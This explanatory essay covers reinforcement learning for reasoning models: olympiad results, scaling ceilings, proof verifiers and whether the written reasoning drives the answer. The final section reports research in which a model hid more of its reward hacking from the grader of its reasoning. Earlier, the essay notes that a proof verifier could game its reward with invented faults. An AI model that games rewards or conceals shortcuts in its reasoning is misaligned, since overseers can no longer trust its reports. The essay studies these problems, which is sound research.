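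OpenAI had o3 write about 1,000 programs per olympiad problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most thinking. These submissions scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had scored 213 with the same number of submissions. o3 often wrote a slow but simple program in its chain of thought and compared its outputs with those of its faster one. OpenAI reports that this checking emerged from reinforcement learning and served part of the purpose of the earlier selection method.

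The comparison is limited, partly because the o3 version that attempted the olympiad problems had more training and more recent data than o1-ioi, though its training data ended before the contest. OpenAI did not report o3's results with the old selection method, so we can't tell whether that method would still have helped. Picking 50 programs out of 1,000 is also a crude kind of selection.

Elaborate methods for choosing which programs to submit remained useful for openly available models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the chip company Nvidia that also groups programs by their behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. With this system, gpt-oss-120b became the first model with downloadable weights to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad.

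By 2026 developers were also running several copies of a model as agents that divide a task and combine their results. Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* reports that Meta does this with its Muse Spark model to improve performance without a longer wait. If ten agents each think for five minutes at once, they use 50 minutes of computation, but the user waits little more than five. Such gains come partly from how the developer organizes the agents, so they are not evidence for outcome rewards in particular.

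### A training curve with a ceiling

OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of compute. Accuracy can't rise past 100%, so the line has to bend somewhere. Khatri and colleagues set out to predict where. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU hours in all. They fitted this curve:

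R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is accuracy after compute C, R₀ is accuracy at the start, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61% and a B of about 2. With those values and an invented starting accuracy of 25%, the curve gives:

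| Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 32% |
| C_mid | 43% |
| 2 × C_mid | 54% |
| 4 × C_mid | 59% |
| 8 × C_mid | 60% |

The first two doublings each add about 11 points, the next adds 5, and the last adds less than 2. Near its middle, the curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, so a chart like OpenAI's can't show how close the ceiling is.

To test the curve, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a long run and extended it to 100,000. The later results closely followed the prediction. This is good evidence for the smooth scaling in claim (d), at least on problems like those in training.

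The ceiling depended on the training recipe. One program generates the responses and another computes the updates, and small rounding differences between them distort the probability ratios that GRPO uses. In one early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Other choices mostly affected the speed of progress. Dividing by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO had removed, made little difference.

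Some training recipes that did well in short runs fell behind in long ones. A model that stops improving may therefore have reached the limit of its recipe rather than of answer rewards in general, which is another reason to be cautious about the plateaus researchers saw before 2024. A larger base model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute used on the smaller model.

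### More training or more thinking?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts. A later version, which labels the relative amounts of compute, shows that both charts cover a range of about 100 times. Over that range, more thinking raised o1's accuracy on the AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, while more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Training therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so by this estimate 10,000 times more training raises accuracy about as much as 100 times more thinking.

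A chart from o3's launch fits the estimate. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold from the early stages of o1 to the end of o3. The extra training let o3 match o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, as expected under Ord's rule for a tenfold increase in training compute.

Ord argues that these gains were cheap only because reinforcement learning started as such a small share of the total training cost. In his example, if it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times more of it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of about 9%. But if it already costs as much as pretraining, using ten times more raises the total from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected scaling up this training to bring perhaps one or two more jumps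 in reasoning ability before the cheap gains ended.

The argument about cost is sound, but the exchange rate is less certain. Ord estimated it mainly from one company's results on one exam, reading the slopes off published charts. Khatri and colleagues also found that better training methods and larger models can change what a given amount of training achieves. Ord's rate therefore describes how OpenAI's early models improved, and a laboratory with a better method could achieve a better one.

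Ord also separates two effects of the training. It makes a model somewhat more accurate at a fixed length of reasoning, and it lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning. When he compared two Claude models from Anthropic, one of them trained to reason, the second effect was much larger, with chains of thought about 30 times as long. If that holds generally, the main benefit of reinforcement learning on the chain of thought has been to let models make use of much longer reasoning.

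### Longer runs in 2026

Companies reported further steady gains in 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", meaning that scores rise by about the same number of points each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Its developers chose not to distil another model's reasoning because they believed a model should learn its capabilities instead of inheriting them. Meta reported a similar pattern in Muse Spark's scores during training.

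In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such trends can predict later progress. They trained one copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on those plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted a straight line and a curve with a ceiling to results from the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, nearly doubling the compute.

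A straight line and a curve with a ceiling both fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly, so the early results could not show which was right. Afterwards, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the ceiling curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. A company that reports a straight line may not have trained long enough to see results level off.

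### Forecasts made after o1

In November 2024, Aidan McLaughlin predicted that models like o1 would not "meaningfully generalize beyond their training". A forum post, *the problem with reasoners by aidan mclaughlin*, collects his main evidence. o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing, and o1-mini only matched the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on a test of emotional understanding. McLaughlin expected such models to remain limited to subjects with almost unlimited practice problems whose answers can be checked.

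A forum comment in January 2025 made a similar forecast. Its writer expected little transfer, because being very good at programming doesn't make someone exceptionally good at booking plane tickets. The writer also expected the approach to level off, since most subjects lack clear rules for judging success like those of Go, and a model can exploit an imperfect judge. But the writer didn't rule out that training on sufficiently varied tasks would suddenly start to generalize.

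In mathematics and programming, results kept improving after o1. o3's Codeforces rating was more than 1,000 points higher than o1's, and within about a year reasoning models had nearly perfect scores on exams like the AIME. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* was closer to right in predicting that these models would become superhuman in a narrow range of abstract tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

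The forecast that training on one kind of problem would bring limited gains on others has proved more accurate, though not entirely. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to the training improved programming but did not help on every other task.

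Cheng and colleagues explain this as a change in how often a model uses each strategy. Suppose a base model uses strategy A for 50% of its attempts, B for 30% and C for 20%, and only A and B work on the training problems. In their idealized account, long training eliminates C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. A new task that needs B gets easier, while one that needs C becomes impossible. Real training is less extreme, but the team found that models did use fewer strategies afterwards. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the base model.

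Both sceptical forecasts also assumed that rewards would mostly be limited to tasks where they were easy to compute. A reply in the post about McLaughlin's essay disputed this, arguing that training needs only a judge slightly better than the model's own guesses, not perfect checking. The best public test of that idea came from mathematical proofs.

Opinion about the wider consequences changed faster than the evidence. In a podcast episode recorded in January 2026, Rob Wiblin says that o1 and o3 led many people to expect transformative AI soon, but that by late 2025 they expected it later than they had before reasoning models appeared.

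### A reward for whole proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they are hard to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and then rated them correct. The skills learned from answer rewards had therefore not fully transferred even within mathematics. To address this, the team trained a model to judge proofs and used its scores as the reward.

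**The verifier.** The team collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's grade. Its reward was

1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|

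as long as it followed the required format. If the expert gave 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 earned 1 and a prediction of 0 earned 0.5.

A verifier can exploit this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults. The team had experts grade the verifier's reports and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an accurate grade with made-up reasons earned little. On test proofs, the average quality score the meta-verifier gave the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before.

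**The proof writer.** The model that writes proofs also had to grade its own work. For a response in the right format, its reward was

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The verifier supplies the grade. The quality of the self-assessment is its accuracy, calculated as for the verifier, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. If the meta-verifier gives an honest assessment full marks, the rewards are:

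| Proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The model earns no reward for presenting a faulty proof as correct, some for admitting the faults, and far more for a correct proof. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix the faults before it finishes.

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. The team generated many reports on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults each report listed. If it confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no report identified a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

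For the hardest problems, DeepSeek also used a search. It started with 64 proofs and generated 64 verification reports on each. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports and asked the model for an improved proof from every pair. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. With this search, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

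Both search and learned judges came back, but in a different form from the one researchers expected in 2023. The search revises complete proofs instead of branching after every step. The verifier has to read every step, but it returns one grade for the whole proof, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole response. *DeepSeekMath-V2* addresses one part of the original case for step rewards, that bad reasoning can reach a right answer. Step rewards were also meant to strengthen a weak training signal by rewarding each good step separately, which *DeepSeekMath-V2* does not do.

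The reward is also a rubric reward, in which a model grades a response against written criteria. Rubrics can extend reinforcement learning to other work without an answer key, such as essays or advice. Essay graders are harder to validate than proof graders, because experts disagree more about what counts as a fault in an essay.

### Rewards for individual steps

Researchers did continue to work on true step rewards. Cui, Yuan and colleagues proposed PRIME, short for process reinforcement through implicit rewards, in early 2025. PRIME trains a scoring model only on whether final answers are correct, then derives a reward for every token from it. The reward is proportional to

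log(probability under the scoring model / probability under a reference model)

If the scoring model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.2, the token's reward is 0.69 times a positive constant. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is negative by the same amount. The method needs no human step labels and can update the scoring model during training. As in *Math-Shepherd*, though, the information about steps ultimately comes from final answers, so the rewards don't show whether a person would accept the reasoning.

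The strongest scaling results did not depend on step rewards. Khatri and colleagues scaled training to 100,000 GPU hours with one reward per response, and left denser rewards for future work. Step rewards might still make training more efficient, especially on problems a model rarely solves, but they have not proved necessary for steady improvement.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

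A correct answer after a long chain of thought doesn't prove that the model needed the chain. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They measured two properties of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning before and after training it with answer rewards.

Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The team cut the chain of thought off at every token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability it gave its final answer with the probability after the full chain. If that probability is 95% before the model writes anything and still 95% at the end, the reasoning has had no effect and the score is near zero. If it rises from 5% to 95% only near the end, the score is high.

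Sufficiency means that the reasoning alone points to an answer. The team removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

Training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was essentially fixed before it reasoned. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

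Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, these models scored about five points higher on average than the ones that reasoned. Where either measure had ended high, the reasoning models scored 18 points higher. Answer rewards encouraged useful reasoning mainly on tasks that required it. The models were small and could solve many of the short puzzles directly, so the results are weak evidence about a competition problem that takes R1 10,000 tokens. They still show that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that the reasoning text explains the answer.

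The team found two remedies that worked. The first was to fine-tune the model on 64 worked explanations before reinforcement learning, which they tried on eight of the worst tasks. Final causal importance was around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The second was to add a reward for either property to the answer reward, which improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy.

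Training directly on the written reasoning has its own risks, as Google found when it analysed an existing training run that had done so. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), includes measurements of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes these measurements.

During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The first run was small and not part of any production model, but the comparison supports Google's conclusion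 that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less.

The result fits OpenAI's reason for leaving o1's chain of thought free of such pressure. The rewards that Yu and colleagues added also act on the written reasoning, so they might have a similar effect. They may be safer because they favor text that leads to the answer and don't penalize the model for admitting a shortcut. The team checked that the model was not gaming the sufficiency reward by repeating the question, but did not test whether it had learned to hide shortcuts.
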